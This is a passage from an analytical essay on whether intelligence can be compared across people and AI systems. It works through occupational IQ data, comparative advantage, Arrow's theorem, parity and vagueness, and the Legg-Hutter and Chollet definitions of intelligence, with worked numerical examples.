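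We can use Wolfram's figures to estimate roughly how much the occupations overlap. If 24.1% of the variance is between occupations, the standard deviation within a typical occupation is 15 × √0.759, or about 13 points. If scores in each occupation follow a bell curve with that spread, about 16% of packers would score above the population average of 100, and about 14% of physical scientists would score below it. A randomly chosen packer would outscore a randomly chosen physical scientist about 7% of the time.

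Those are the two most extreme occupations out of 360, and less extreme ones overlap much more. Occupations one standard deviation above and below the typical occupation's average have averages of about 107 and 93. A random worker from the lower one would outscore a random worker from the higher one about 21% of the time. These calculations are approximate, partly because scores vary less within occupations with high averages.

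Occupation is an even weaker guide to intelligence among the most successful people. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg and colleagues (2023) studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a cognitive test for military service. Men with higher scores generally earned more, but ability levelled off above about €60,000 a year. Differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability.

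Much of the link between intelligence and occupation seems to come from education. Hauser (2010), in *Causes and Consequences of Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Course*, concluded that IQ affects economic success almost entirely through how much schooling people get. Among people with the same schooling, IQ made little difference to job performance, occupational standing or earnings. If that is right, we can infer something about a doctor's intelligence from her job, but mainly because she got through medical school. Someone who already knew about her education would learn little more from her job.

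Occupations also differ in the kind of ability their workers have. In *More than General Intelligence*, Edwards and DeYoung (2026) analysed the scores of nearly 19,000 young Americans from two generations on ten tests. Besides general intelligence (g), they found three narrower abilities, which they called tech, speed and math-verbal. Mechanics, metal workers and engineers scored high in tech ability, while lawyers and religious workers scored low. Among men, tech ability was related to occupation about 80% as strongly as g was.

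Other psychologists have long argued that narrower abilities add almost nothing to the predictive power of g, but they were mostly trying to predict job performance. Edwards and DeYoung looked at education, income and occupational status, and found that the narrower abilities together were 30 to 57% as important as g. A lawyer who would make a poor mechanic may therefore lack tech ability in particular, and her failure at a garage would be a poor guide to her general intelligence.

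### Why the better typist may not do the typing

Even if we knew exactly what job everyone had, we could not tell from that who was best at each job. A lawyer may type faster than her typist and still leave the typing to him, because she could spend that time practising law. Suppose the office has one batch of documents to type each day, and the typist can also do some simple legal work.

| | Lawyer | Typist |
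|---|---|---|
| Time needed to type the day's documents | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| Value of one hour of legal work | $200 | $25 |
| Value of the legal work given up by typing | $600 | $100 |

The lawyer is better at both tasks, so in the terms defined earlier she dominates the typist. If she types the documents herself, she has five hours of an eight-hour day left for legal work and brings in $1,000. If she pays the typist $30 an hour for four hours of typing, she can practise law all day and bring in $1,600, of which she keeps $1,480 after paying him $120. He gains too, because he would have made only $100 from four hours of legal work.

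Economists say that the typist has a comparative advantage in typing, because he gives up less than she does by doing it, even though he is slower. In a market where people do the work that pays them best, jobs tend to follow comparative advantage. Someone who saw only that he types and she does not might wrongly conclude that he is the better typist.

Even if the job test is about what people can do, rather than what they actually do, its result depends on practice. The lawyer can type, but after twenty years of leaving the typing to him, she may be too slow and make too many errors to do his job. A sensible division of labour will then have created a real difference in skill. *g, Jobs, and Life* similarly compares life to a set of mental tests in which different people take different parts. Each of us can become an expert in something that others never try, which makes our achievements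 hard to compare.

Employers also choose people for reasons other than ability. *Meritocracy testocracy jobs and IQ* (2012) describes how the police in New London, Connecticut, turned down Robert Jordan because his test score was too high. He scored 33, equivalent to an IQ of 125, but the department interviewed only people who scored between 20 and 27. It expected cleverer recruits to get bored and leave soon after their expensive training. Jordan sued and lost. It would have been a mistake to infer low intelligence from his failure to become a police officer, since he was rejected for scoring too high.

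Such cases are probably rare. More often, other qualities matter alongside intelligence. In a 2002 paper quoted on the same page, Hauser mentions ambition, perseverance, responsibility, good looks, artistic or physical talent and useful connections. *Cognitive Ability, Wages, and Meritocracy* likewise found that g predicted wages poorly in both blue-collar and white-collar work, and that g alone did not explain which occupations people chose.

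### Why a job is evidence at all

A job is still some evidence of intelligence, and we can use the occupational data to estimate how much. Before we know anything about a British adult, our best guess at their IQ is 100, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If we learn that they work in an occupation with an average of 107, our best guess rises to 107 and the standard deviation falls to about 13. That guess would still often be wrong by more than 10 points.

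How well someone does their job adds less information about their IQ. At the estimated correlation of .31, someone whose performance is one standard deviation below their colleagues' average has an expected IQ about 4 points below theirs. Even if we could measure performance perfectly, knowing it would reduce the standard deviation of that person's likely IQ only from 13 to a little over 12.

These facts are about people who trained for the job and got it. Failing at a job one has never trained for, as with the surgeon and the translator, is even weaker evidence about intelligence.

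All of this evidence depends on the correlations Spearman found. Suppose a job requires one ability, and a trained worker is a standard deviation below average in it. If this ability correlates at .5 with each of the others, we should expect the worker to be half a standard deviation below average in those too. If the correlations were zero, we would have no reason to expect the worker to be below average in anything else, and we would have learned nothing about a general ability.

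Thomson's account leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. If people do well at many tasks because the tasks draw on the same small units, then doing badly at one suggests that some of the units needed for the others are weak. This holds only for minds in which the tasks share units in roughly the same way. Researchers have also reported general factors among animals and among AI models, but we cannot use a correlation within one group to interpret a failure by a member of another.

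In the Scottish sample, arithmetic and vocabulary scores correlated at .48, so a person who is good at arithmetic probably also knows more words than average. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone in that sample but has no vocabulary.

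## If each agent is better at some things, is there a fact about which is smarter?

A pocket calculator and an adult are each better than the other at some things, yet almost everyone would readily call the adult smarter. Ana and Ben are also each better at some things, but which of them was smarter depended on what we meant by "smarter" and how much weight we gave logic puzzles. Any account of the word has to explain why the first pair is easy to compare and the second is hard.

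### How rarely one agent dominates another

An agent that dominates another ranks higher no matter how the tasks are weighted, as long as every task has some positive weight. Dominance is also transitive, so if Ana dominated Ben and Ben dominated Cora, Ana would dominate Cora. But it is only a partial order, meaning it leaves some pairs unranked.

To see how many, take two people at random and n abilities, with scores fine enough to exclude ties. If the abilities are independent, each person has an even chance of leading at each one and leads at all n with probability (1/2)ⁿ. They can't both lead at everything, so we add the two probabilities:

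P(one dominates) = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ

Human abilities are positively correlated, which makes dominance more common. Suppose that scores follow bell curves and that each score is the sum of a common part and a specific part, G + Sᵢ, as in Spearman's model. If all the parts are independent and have equal spread, every pair of abilities correlates at .5.

Now subtract one person's scores from the other's. The difference at ability i is D + Eᵢ, where D is the difference between their common parts and Eᵢ the difference between their specific parts. One person leads everywhere if D is greater than −Eᵢ for every i. A bell curve centred on zero is symmetrical, so D and the n values of −Eᵢ are n + 1 independent draws from the same curve. Each is equally likely to be the largest, so D is the largest with probability 1/(n + 1). The other person leads everywhere if D is the smallest, which is just as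 likely:

P(one dominates) = 2/(n + 1)

| Number of abilities | Chance of dominance if independent | Chance of dominance if correlated at .5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 50 | practically 0 | 4% |

So even among people, in more than four pairs out of five, each person is better than the other at one or more of ten abilities. The calculation does not cover comparisons between a person and a computer program, because their scores may not have a common part.

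### Weights and scales

If neither agent dominates, the obvious remedy is to add up their scores. Let A be the AI system and B the person, as in the job test, and suppose a tester scores both from 0 to 10 on writing code and on planning a long project. A gets 9 for code and 4 for planning, while B gets 6 and 8. If code has weight w and planning has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

A: 9w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 5w

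B: 6w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 2w

A leads when 4 + 5w is greater than 8 − 2w, that is, when w is above 4/7 (about 0.571). At a weight of 0.55, B leads 6.90 to 6.75.

Another tester might record the squares of the same scores. The ranking on each ability stays the same, since 81 is more than 36 just as 9 is more than 6. Yet with the same weight of 0.55, A now leads by 51.75 to 48.60.

| How the tester records the scores | A | B | Weight on code above which A leads |
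|---|---|---|---|
| As they stand | 9 and 4 | 6 and 8 | 0.57 |
| Squared | 81 and 16 | 36 and 64 | 0.52 |
| Square roots | 3 and 2 | 2.45 and 2.83 | 0.60 |

Squaring widens the gaps between high scores more than the gaps between low ones. The step from 8 to 9 becomes 17 points, while the step from 4 to 5 becomes 9. To decide between the two testers, we would have to know whether improving from 8 to 9 at writing code is a bigger gain than improving from 4 to 5, and we can't learn that from a marking scheme that only ranks performances.

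A total score therefore needs a justified scale as well as weights. People who argue about whether coding matters more than planning are usually arguing only about the weights. Even if they agreed on those, they could still disagree about who is ahead if they used different scales.

### "Clever", "healthy" and Arrow's theorem

Many ordinary words raise the same difficulty. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) discuss words whose application depends on several dimensions. Whether Suzy is healthier than Bill, for example, depends on their hearts, their muscles and joints, their freedom from disease and so on. D'Ambrosio and Hedden also give "intelligent" as an example, and "clever" plainly belongs with it.

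On their account, "healthier than" gets its meaning from an aggregation function, a rule that takes everyone's scores on each dimension and returns one overall ranking. For "intelligent", the linguist Galit Sassoon has proposed a simple rule that counts the dimensions on which someone reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 5, B passes twice and A once, so B is more intelligent. With a threshold of 7, they are equal, and with 8.5, A is ahead. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that the rule can also rank two people as equally intelligent when one is better on every dimension. With a threshold of 5, for example, scores of 9 and 9 would tie with scores of 6 and 6.

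To find out which rules are possible, they turn to social choice theory, in which economists study how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. Abilities take the place of voters and agents the place of candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some reasonable-looking conditions on such a rule cannot all hold. Applied to abilities, they are:

- Ranks only: rescaling the scores for any ability makes no difference if it preserves their order, as squaring does.
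- Full ranking: every two agents have a place relative to each other, possibly a tie, and the ranking is transitive.
- Any profiles: the rule works for every possible combination of scores.
- Agreement: an agent that is ahead at every ability is ahead overall.
- Independence: the order of two agents depends only on their own scores, not on a third agent's.
- No dictator: there is no single ability at which being ahead always means being ahead overall.

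If there are at least three agents and a finite number of abilities, no rule satisfies all six.

The reason is fairly easy to see with two abilities if we also assume that the rule treats all pairs with the same pattern of ranks alike. Suppose agent A is better at code and agent B is better at planning. If the better coder always wins overall, code is a dictator, and if the better planner always wins, planning is. Otherwise, any two agents who split the abilities this way must tie, so A ties with B. Now add an agent C that scores 8 for code and 3 for planning. C is ahead of B at code and behind at planning, so they also tie. Transitivity then requires A to tie with C, although A is better than C at both. Arrow's theorem gives the same result without the extra assumption.

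The theorem would make "smarter overall" incoherent if all six conditions applied to it. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find that implausible, since we use such words successfully all the time, so they look for a condition to drop.

If we call one agent smarter than another whenever it is better at most abilities, the rankings can form a circle. Suppose A, B and C finish in that order at coding, in the order B, C, A at planning, and in the order C, A, B at drawing. Then A beats B at two of the three abilities, B beats C at two, and C beats A at two, so each is smarter than one rival and less smart than the other. Accepting this means giving up transitivity, which few philosophers are willing to do. The rule also gives every ability equal weight, which is hard to justify because abilities, unlike voters, have no claim to equal treatment.

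If we don't need to rank every pair of people, we can use dominance alone. But as the figures for ten abilities show, most pairs would then be unranked, including many that seem easy to compare.

Restricting the rule to realistic profiles is reasonable for comparing people with each other, but not for comparing people with machines. D'Ambrosio and Hedden observe that extremely high verbal intelligence seldom goes with extremely poor spatial reasoning, so a rule for "intelligent" might not need to cover that combination. Machines, though, are the agents most likely to have such profiles. Several weaker versions of the requirement to cover every profile also lead to impossibility results.

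They think using more than ranks is more promising. If the gaps between scores are meaningful, as they are between temperatures, and a gap in code can be compared with a gap in planning, a weighted sum satisfies the other five conditions. If each scale also has a true zero and no negative values, as length does, we can instead raise each score to a power that serves as its weight and multiply the results. A then leads only if the weight on code is above 0.63, and changing the units of either scale does not affect the result. The O-ring formula for completing a job is a product of this kind.

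The dimensions may also need different kinds of scale. For example, we can measure how many seconds someone takes to solve a puzzle, but perhaps only rank their essays. Hedden and Nebel, in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (2024), discuss another impossibility theorem, Anna Khmelnitskaya's, for such mixtures and argue that it depends on an overly strict view of what measurement allows. We can't count on a panel of judges to solve the problem by voting, either. List (2002), in *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem*, extended Arrow's framework to people who each rank the options on several dimensions and found a similar impossibility, along with the added risk that one dimension dominates.

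Arrow's theorem rules out a fair total when we have only ranks. Richer scales make a total possible, but infinitely many sets of weights satisfy the conditions, and A leads under some of them while B leads under others.

### Neither smarter nor equal

Perhaps A and B are simply equally smart. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, defends an argument against that answer, the small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa introduced. Her opening example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Each was more creative in some respects, and there is no obvious way in which either was more creative overall. Applied to A and B, the argument runs:

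- Neither A nor B is smarter than the other.
- A+, a slightly improved version of A, is smarter than A.
- A+ is not smarter than B.
- Therefore A and B are not equally smart, since anything smarter than A would then be smarter than B.

If we compare A and B by a weighted sum of their scores, they tie only if the weight on code is exactly 4/7. With that weight, raising A's code score from 9 to 9.1 would put A ahead. But few people who find the comparison difficult would think an extra tenth of a point settled it.

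A and B might have an exact order that we just don't know. Chang answers this objection with a hiring committee that has to decide whether Aye or Bea has shown more philosophical talent. The members read everything, consult widely, argue at length and conclude that neither has. Chang says they are not merely uncertain, because their research gives them evidence that neither is ahead. This is persuasive about their state of mind, but they could also be confident because they have missed something. Her case is stronger for taste. Someone who has tried a cup of coffee and a cup of tea can surely know that neither tastes better to them, even if a slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea would not taste better than the coffee either.

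Anyone who accepts the argument and thinks two things can only be compared as better, worse or equal must conclude that there is no fact about which of A and B is smarter. In that case, the ranking premise of the job test is false.

Some writers on AI doubt such comparisons because they think intelligence consists of many capacities tied to particular environments. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls them pluralists and contrasts them with realists, who think intelligence is a single capacity. Pluralists hold that ranking different kinds of system by intelligence is impossible or meaningless. A desert ant, for example, finds its way home by tracking distance and direction, a method that would work badly in a forest. In the pluralist's view, the ant and a human navigator are solving different problems.

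That makes sense for ants, but it is less convincing for an AI system and a person who both have to make the same program run. Pluralism also has a drawback, which Oldenburg and colleagues point out themselves. If every strategy that works in its own surroundings counts as intelligent, nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word distinguishes almost nothing.

### Parity

Chang accepts that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other and that they were not equally creative, but she denies that this makes them incomparable. She imagines a series of sculptors starting with Michelangelo, each a little worse than the one before in a single respect and otherwise the same, and ending with Talentlessi, who is very bad. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. She then claims that a small change in one respect cannot make a comparable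 pair incomparable. If so, we can go back up the series one sculptor at a time, and Mozart remains comparable with each, including Michelangelo.

Ruth Chang concludes that, since "better", "worse" and "equal" all fail to describe the pair, there must be a fourth way for two things to compare, which she calls being "on a par".

She acknowledges exceptions to her claim about small changes. If we compared agents by dominance alone, and A scored 9 and 7.9 in two respects while B scored 6 and 8, the two would be incomparable. Raising A's 7.9 to 8 would then make A dominate. The claim applies only where we can trade one respect off against another. Intelligence seems to be such a case, because we weigh a person's strong memory against their weak reasoning when we judge how clever they are.

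If A and B are on a par, the ranking premise is false even though they are comparable. A person could reasonably say that the AI system is in the same league as B without saying that it is as smart as B or less smart.

### Or only vague?

The series of sculptors looks a lot like the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. We respond by saying that "heap" is vague, rather than concluding that a single grain is a heap. The philosopher John Broome argues that hard comparisons are vague in the same way (*Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, in Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability*, 2022).

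He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange, and bluish purple is definitely not. For some colours in between, there is no definite answer to whether they are redder than the orange. A sharpening of "redder" is one precise way of drawing the line, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening.

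We can treat weights as sharpenings of "smarter". Suppose that any weight on code from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable, and keep all the scores fixed except B's for planning. A leads at weight w if that score is below

4 + 3w/(1 − w)

This comes to 6 at a weight of 0.4 and 8.5 at 0.6. If B scores below 6 for planning, A is definitely smarter, and if B scores above 8.5, B is. B's actual score of 8 lies between the two, so it is indefinite which of them is smarter. (It can also be vague how large a difference has to be before it counts, as Silk argues in *Comparative Vagueness*.)

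Broome once relied on what he called the collapsing principle. Roughly, if it is definitely false that A is smarter than B, but not definitely false that B is smarter than A, then B has the better claim and is definitely smarter. If the principle is true, there is no middle zone in which "A is smarter" and "B is smarter" are both definitely false, and parity would have to be in that zone.

He now concedes that the principle has exceptions. Luke Elson imagines a traveller who prefers any large country to any country that is not large and has no other preferences about size. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France as a destination, and it is indeterminate whether France is better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, and so definitely large. Applied to France and China, it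 implies that France is definitely not large. Elson still defends the vagueness view in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, but without the principle.

Broome's other argument is about degrees. In the example, B leads on about a quarter of the reasonable weights if its planning score is 6.5, and on about six-sevenths of them if the score is 8. So B's claim to be smarter grows gradually, as it should. If the two were on a par throughout the middle zone, a better planning score would seem to bring B no closer to being smarter. Broome regards this as evidence rather than proof, since the degrees might have another explanation. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, also casts doubt on the idea that vagueness rules out incommensurability, and describes a formal model that includes both.

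Chang replies that we resolve the two kinds of case differently. If we have to classify Herbert, who has some hair but not much, as "bald" or "not bald", we may flip a coin, and two people who classify him differently don't really disagree. It would be wrong to flip a coin to decide which of Mozart and Michelangelo is more creative. People who disagree about them give reasons for their views and for weighting one aspect of creativity above another.

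People argue about intelligence in this way. Someone who thinks planning matters more than coding will say that a good planner can find help with the code, and won't see the disagreement as a choice between two equally good definitions. But this doesn't rule out vagueness. Chang allows that there might be a kind of vagueness whose borderline cases are open to argument, though she says its defenders would have to explain it.

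The two views differ on the ranking premise, which can be true if "smarter" is vague in Broome's way. On every sharpening, one of the two agents is at least as smart as the other, though which one varies. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue that every comparative works like this. They regard comparability as part of the logic of words such as "more", like transitivity. If someone invents the word "glof" and tells us that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, we know that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reject one set of their arguments, which starts from the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good.

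The job test is still unsound even if Dorr and colleagues are right. On the sharpenings where A leads, A is at least as intelligent as B but cannot do B's job, so the bridge premise is false on those sharpenings.

### Can context choose the weights?

People usually have some purpose when they discuss who is smarter. A manager who needs a program rewritten might give code a weight of 0.8, and A would lead by 8.0 to 6.4. If she needed someone to run a project for a year, she might give code a weight of 0.2, and B would lead by 7.6 to 5.0. Contextualists hold that such purposes help determine what "smarter" means on a given occasion, so there can be a fact about who is smarter in each context even if there is none independent of context.

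Chang rejects a version of this. Suppose you have bet that Mozart was not more creative than Michelangelo. Your interest in the result does not affect who was more creative. A contextualist can agree, and this is true. The manager's purpose determines which question she is asking, but the scores then determine the answer, even if she dislikes it.

Contextualism has a different weakness. If the manager says A is smarter and her colleague, who has another project in mind, says B is, then on this view they don't contradict each other. Dorr and colleagues give the example of asking whether a seminar is at least as long as Fifth Avenue, where "long" refers to time for the seminar and distance for the avenue. Some arguments about AI probably are misunderstandings of this sort. In others, both people want to know which agent is smarter without having a particular purpose for it in mind, and contextualism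 doesn't help them much. D'Ambrosio and Hedden also let context rule out some ways of combining the dimensions, but they expect that more than one will often remain.

Contextualism may also explain why the job test can feel so convincing. People who compare themselves with an AI system by thinking about their own work have chosen a context that gives the most weight to abilities they have practised for years. They may well be smarter in that context, but the system might be smarter by the standards of a different job.

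### Easy comparisons

Many crossing profiles are more lopsided than A's and B's. Suppose D scores 6 for code and 4.2 for planning. D is slightly better than A at planning, so A does not dominate D. But A leads on any weighted sum that gives code more than a sixteenth of the weight. Anyone who considers weights from 0.4 to 0.6 reasonable can say that A is definitely smarter, and A would also come out ahead on both of the manager's projects.

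Chang's argument for parity depends on cases like this. She writes that a notable example of one kind of thing is almost always comparable with a "nominal" example of another, as Mozart is with Talentlessi. Those who believe in incomparability can agree. Carlson (2003), in *John Broomes argument mot ojämförbara värden*, describes a partial form of incomparability in which a very successful career as a stuntman might be clearly better for you than a very poor one as a philosopher, and a very successful career as a philosopher clearly better than a very poor one as a stuntman. Only careers with roughly equal success in their own fields might be incomparable. Someone who compares agents by dominance alone, or a pluralist who rejects all comparisons between different kinds of system, would have to deny that such cases are easy, which is a reason to doubt both positions.

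Easy comparisons may also be common. Take two independent abilities, measured on scales with the same spread, and two random people. Half the time, one person scores higher on both abilities. If we also rank people whenever the same person comes out ahead at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 on the first ability, with the rest on the second, we can rank about 87% of pairs. We can check this by plotting the two differences between their scores as a point on a plane, where every direction from the centre is equally likely. The order changes between the two extreme weights only for points in two opposite wedges of 22.6 degrees each, which make up about 13% of the circle.

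The calculator and the adult are even easier to compare. Suppose the calculator scores 10 for arithmetic and 0 for nine other abilities, while the adult scores 5 for all ten. The calculator leads only if arithmetic has more than half the total weight. With equal weights, the adult leads by 5 to 1, and still leads if the scores are squared or cubed. Raising them to the fourth power puts the calculator ahead, by 1,000 to 625. But on that scale, the step from 5 to 10 is fifteen times as large as the step from 0 to 5, and it is hard to think of a reason to measure ability that way.

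## Can a general definition of intelligence provide the common scale?

The adult outscores the calculator under any weights most people would accept, but whether A outscores B depends on which reasonable weights we choose. A definition of intelligence that fixed the weights for everybody would settle cases like the second. Several computer scientists have tried to write one that applies to any agent, regardless of what humans are good at.

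### Universal intelligence

The best-known attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It starts from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, where a reward is a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In one example, the agent repeatedly guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar each time it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The agent can be a program or a person pressing keys, and almost any game, puzzle or job can be described in the same way.

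An agent's score in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, but which agent scores higher can depend on how many rounds we count. Suppose a quick agent earns 0.9 per round from the start, while an explorer earns 0.2 per round for 80 rounds and 1.0 after that. The quick agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the explorer leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a period by admitting only environments where the total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment sets its own balance between early and late success. The limit also puts all environments on one scale, but only by stipulation, since nobody has shown that earning half the reward in a coin game is as great an achievement as earning half the reward in a maze.

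Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program can simulate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight, and simpler ones get more. Legg and Hutter base this on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers equally well, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference for simple explanations.

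To measure simplicity, they use K, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment to a particular computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight. If V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, its universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here is a toy version with only three environments and unrealistically short programs:

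| Environment | K | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a number sequence | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Guessing biased coins | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Finding the way through a maze | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.600

B: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.575

A is slightly more intelligent by this measure, although B does better in two of the three environments.

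Nobody can work out the full sum, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes it hard to build a practical test. Even so, the formula clearly implies that IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, would score very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue could do nothing else. A simple program that records which actions have paid off, and usually repeats them, would score higher. Legg and Hutter say it is hard to know how people would score. Much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses, so they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score not far below us.

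Jobs have almost no weight in this measure. If the shortest program for a job is 1,000 bits long, which is surely an underestimate for a real office, failing at it completely lowers an agent's score by at most 2^(−1000). An agent that can't do the job could easily score higher than one that can, so the bridge premise of the job test is false if "intelligent" means what Legg and Hutter propose.

This is also a reason to doubt the weights. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the score depends almost entirely on the rest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the definition. Preferring simple explanations may well be intelligent, but that doesn't mean success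 in a simple world should count for more than success in a complicated one.

### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Suppose a second reference machine has a built-in command for mazes, so that the maze takes one bit to describe and the number sequence takes three. The two environments then swap weights. A now scores 0.3375 and B scores 0.65, so B is more intelligent by this measure, although neither A nor B has changed.

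Legg and Hutter knew that which of two agents ranks higher could depend on the machine. They pointed out that one machine can simulate another with a program of fixed length, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any value of K. They expected this number to be small for reasonable machines, and thought that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

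Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of weights can matter. They imagine an environment in which the agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where it gets the maximum reward forever, or to hell, where it gets nothing. They give this environment 99.9% of the total weight and divide the remaining 0.1% among all the others. This meets the formal requirements, since every environment still has some weight. But any agent that makes the right first move scores above 0.999 and any other agent scores below 0.001, regardless of how they do in the other environments.

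A small change of machine is enough for this. Adding about ten bits to the shortest program for every other environment cuts the weight of each to about a thousandth, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. So the ranking can change even if the fixed number of bits is small.

Leike and Hutter use constructions of this kind to prove that any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing at all, can score as close as we like to the highest possible score under some choice of weights. They also prove that AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score on a given machine, can score as close as we like to the lowest on another. They conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

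Dominance does not provide a common scale either. For any two agents that behave differently, Leike and Hutter can construct an environment that leads to a situation where the two would act differently, then rewards one and punishes the other. Each agent therefore beats the other in some environment, so neither dominates across all computable environments. By contrast, when we compared random pairs of people on ten correlated abilities, one person dominated the other 18% of the time.

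The results about scores, unlike the one about dominance, depend on contrived choices of machine, and Leike and Hutter say that some of the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural. If every natural machine ranked the adult above the calculator, we could still say that the adult was definitely smarter, just as we could when every reasonable choice of weights gave that ranking. But it is hard to say which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to identify them by how short a program each needed to simulate the others, but the calculation had no solution. We could require a short translation to and from some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. The definition replaces the question of how much planning matters with one about programming languages, and nobody has yet settled either question.

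### Learning efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) thinks a single scale for all possible agents is the wrong aim. He also objects to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because developers can make a system as skilled as they like by giving it built-in knowledge or training data. If a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, since nobody is born knowing chess, but a chess program's skill may come from its programmers' intelligence instead.

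He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill at new tasks. Leaving out some details, each task contributes

value of the task × skill × generalisation difficulty / (built-in knowledge + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks. Built-in knowledge is the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system starts with. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training, as a fraction of the same solution. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system must still work out even if it has its starting knowledge and the simplest program that does perfectly in training.

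For example, suppose A and B reach the same skill at a task of value 1. B starts with 0.2 of the solution, receives 0.4 as experience and faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, so we multiply B's skill by 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1. A starts with 0.5, receives 0.7 and faces a difficulty of 0.3, so we multiply A's skill by 0.3 / (0.5 + 0.7) = 0.25. B comes out four times as intelligent on this task, although a skill test afterwards would show no difference.

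Chollet also measures information by the length of the shortest program, so his formula needs a reference machine too. The choice of reference machine matters less in his formula, because ten extra bits add only 1% to a 1,000-bit solution but cut one of Legg and Hutter's weights by a factor of about a thousand. Someone still has to choose the tasks and their values, which Chollet calls subjective. He would choose tasks that matter to humans, since those are the only ones we can meaningfully assess at present.

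For a fair comparison, he requires a set of tasks that both systems can learn and a fixed threshold of skill that both can reach. He also recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, because fully measuring that knowledge is usually impractical. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience, on average, to reach the threshold. Comparing the highest skill each system reaches would not compare their intelligence.

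Suppose an insurance company introduces a new kind of policy and gives A and B the same job handling claims. To meet Chollet's conditions, the company would have to alter the job. B can inspect a flooded house and A can't, while A can answer customers in thirty languages and B can't, so the company would have to remove both duties. It might set the threshold at 95% correct decisions. It could invent the policy's rules so that A gains less from the insurance manuals in its training data, but A would still know far more about insurance in general. Similar knowledge is the hardest of Chollet's conditions for a person and a language model to meet.

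The company then counts how many claims, each followed by a correction from a supervisor, they need to reach the threshold. (This is only a rough measure of experience in Chollet's sense, because some claims teach more than others.)

| Kind of claim | Claims A needs | Claims B needs |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90 | 150 |
| Disputed | 300 | 80 |

If both kinds of claim count equally, A needs 195 claims on average and B needs 115, so B is more intelligent. If routine claims have weight w, A needs 90w + 300(1 − w) and B needs 150w + 80(1 − w), so A is more intelligent when w is above 11/14, or about 0.79. Ben was quicker than Ana at every task, but when each of two learners is quicker at some tasks, we need weights again.

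Chollet mentions that a definition of intelligence could also include efficiency in time, energy and computing power. A would easily win on time, since it might get through its 300 disputed claims in an hour, while B takes two weeks over 80.

A might also never reach 95% on disputed claims, however many it sees. Chollet's conditions would then exclude the task from the comparison, because the two systems can't both learn it. The job test, by contrast, relies on tasks that one of the agents can't do. Excluding the task seems too generous to A, since an agent could avoid an unfavourable comparison by being unable to learn. Chollet's formula is stricter, because if we keep disputed claims in the average, A gets nothing for them and its score falls. But disputed claims are only one of the tasks we include, so A could still finish ahead of B.

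### A vote among environments

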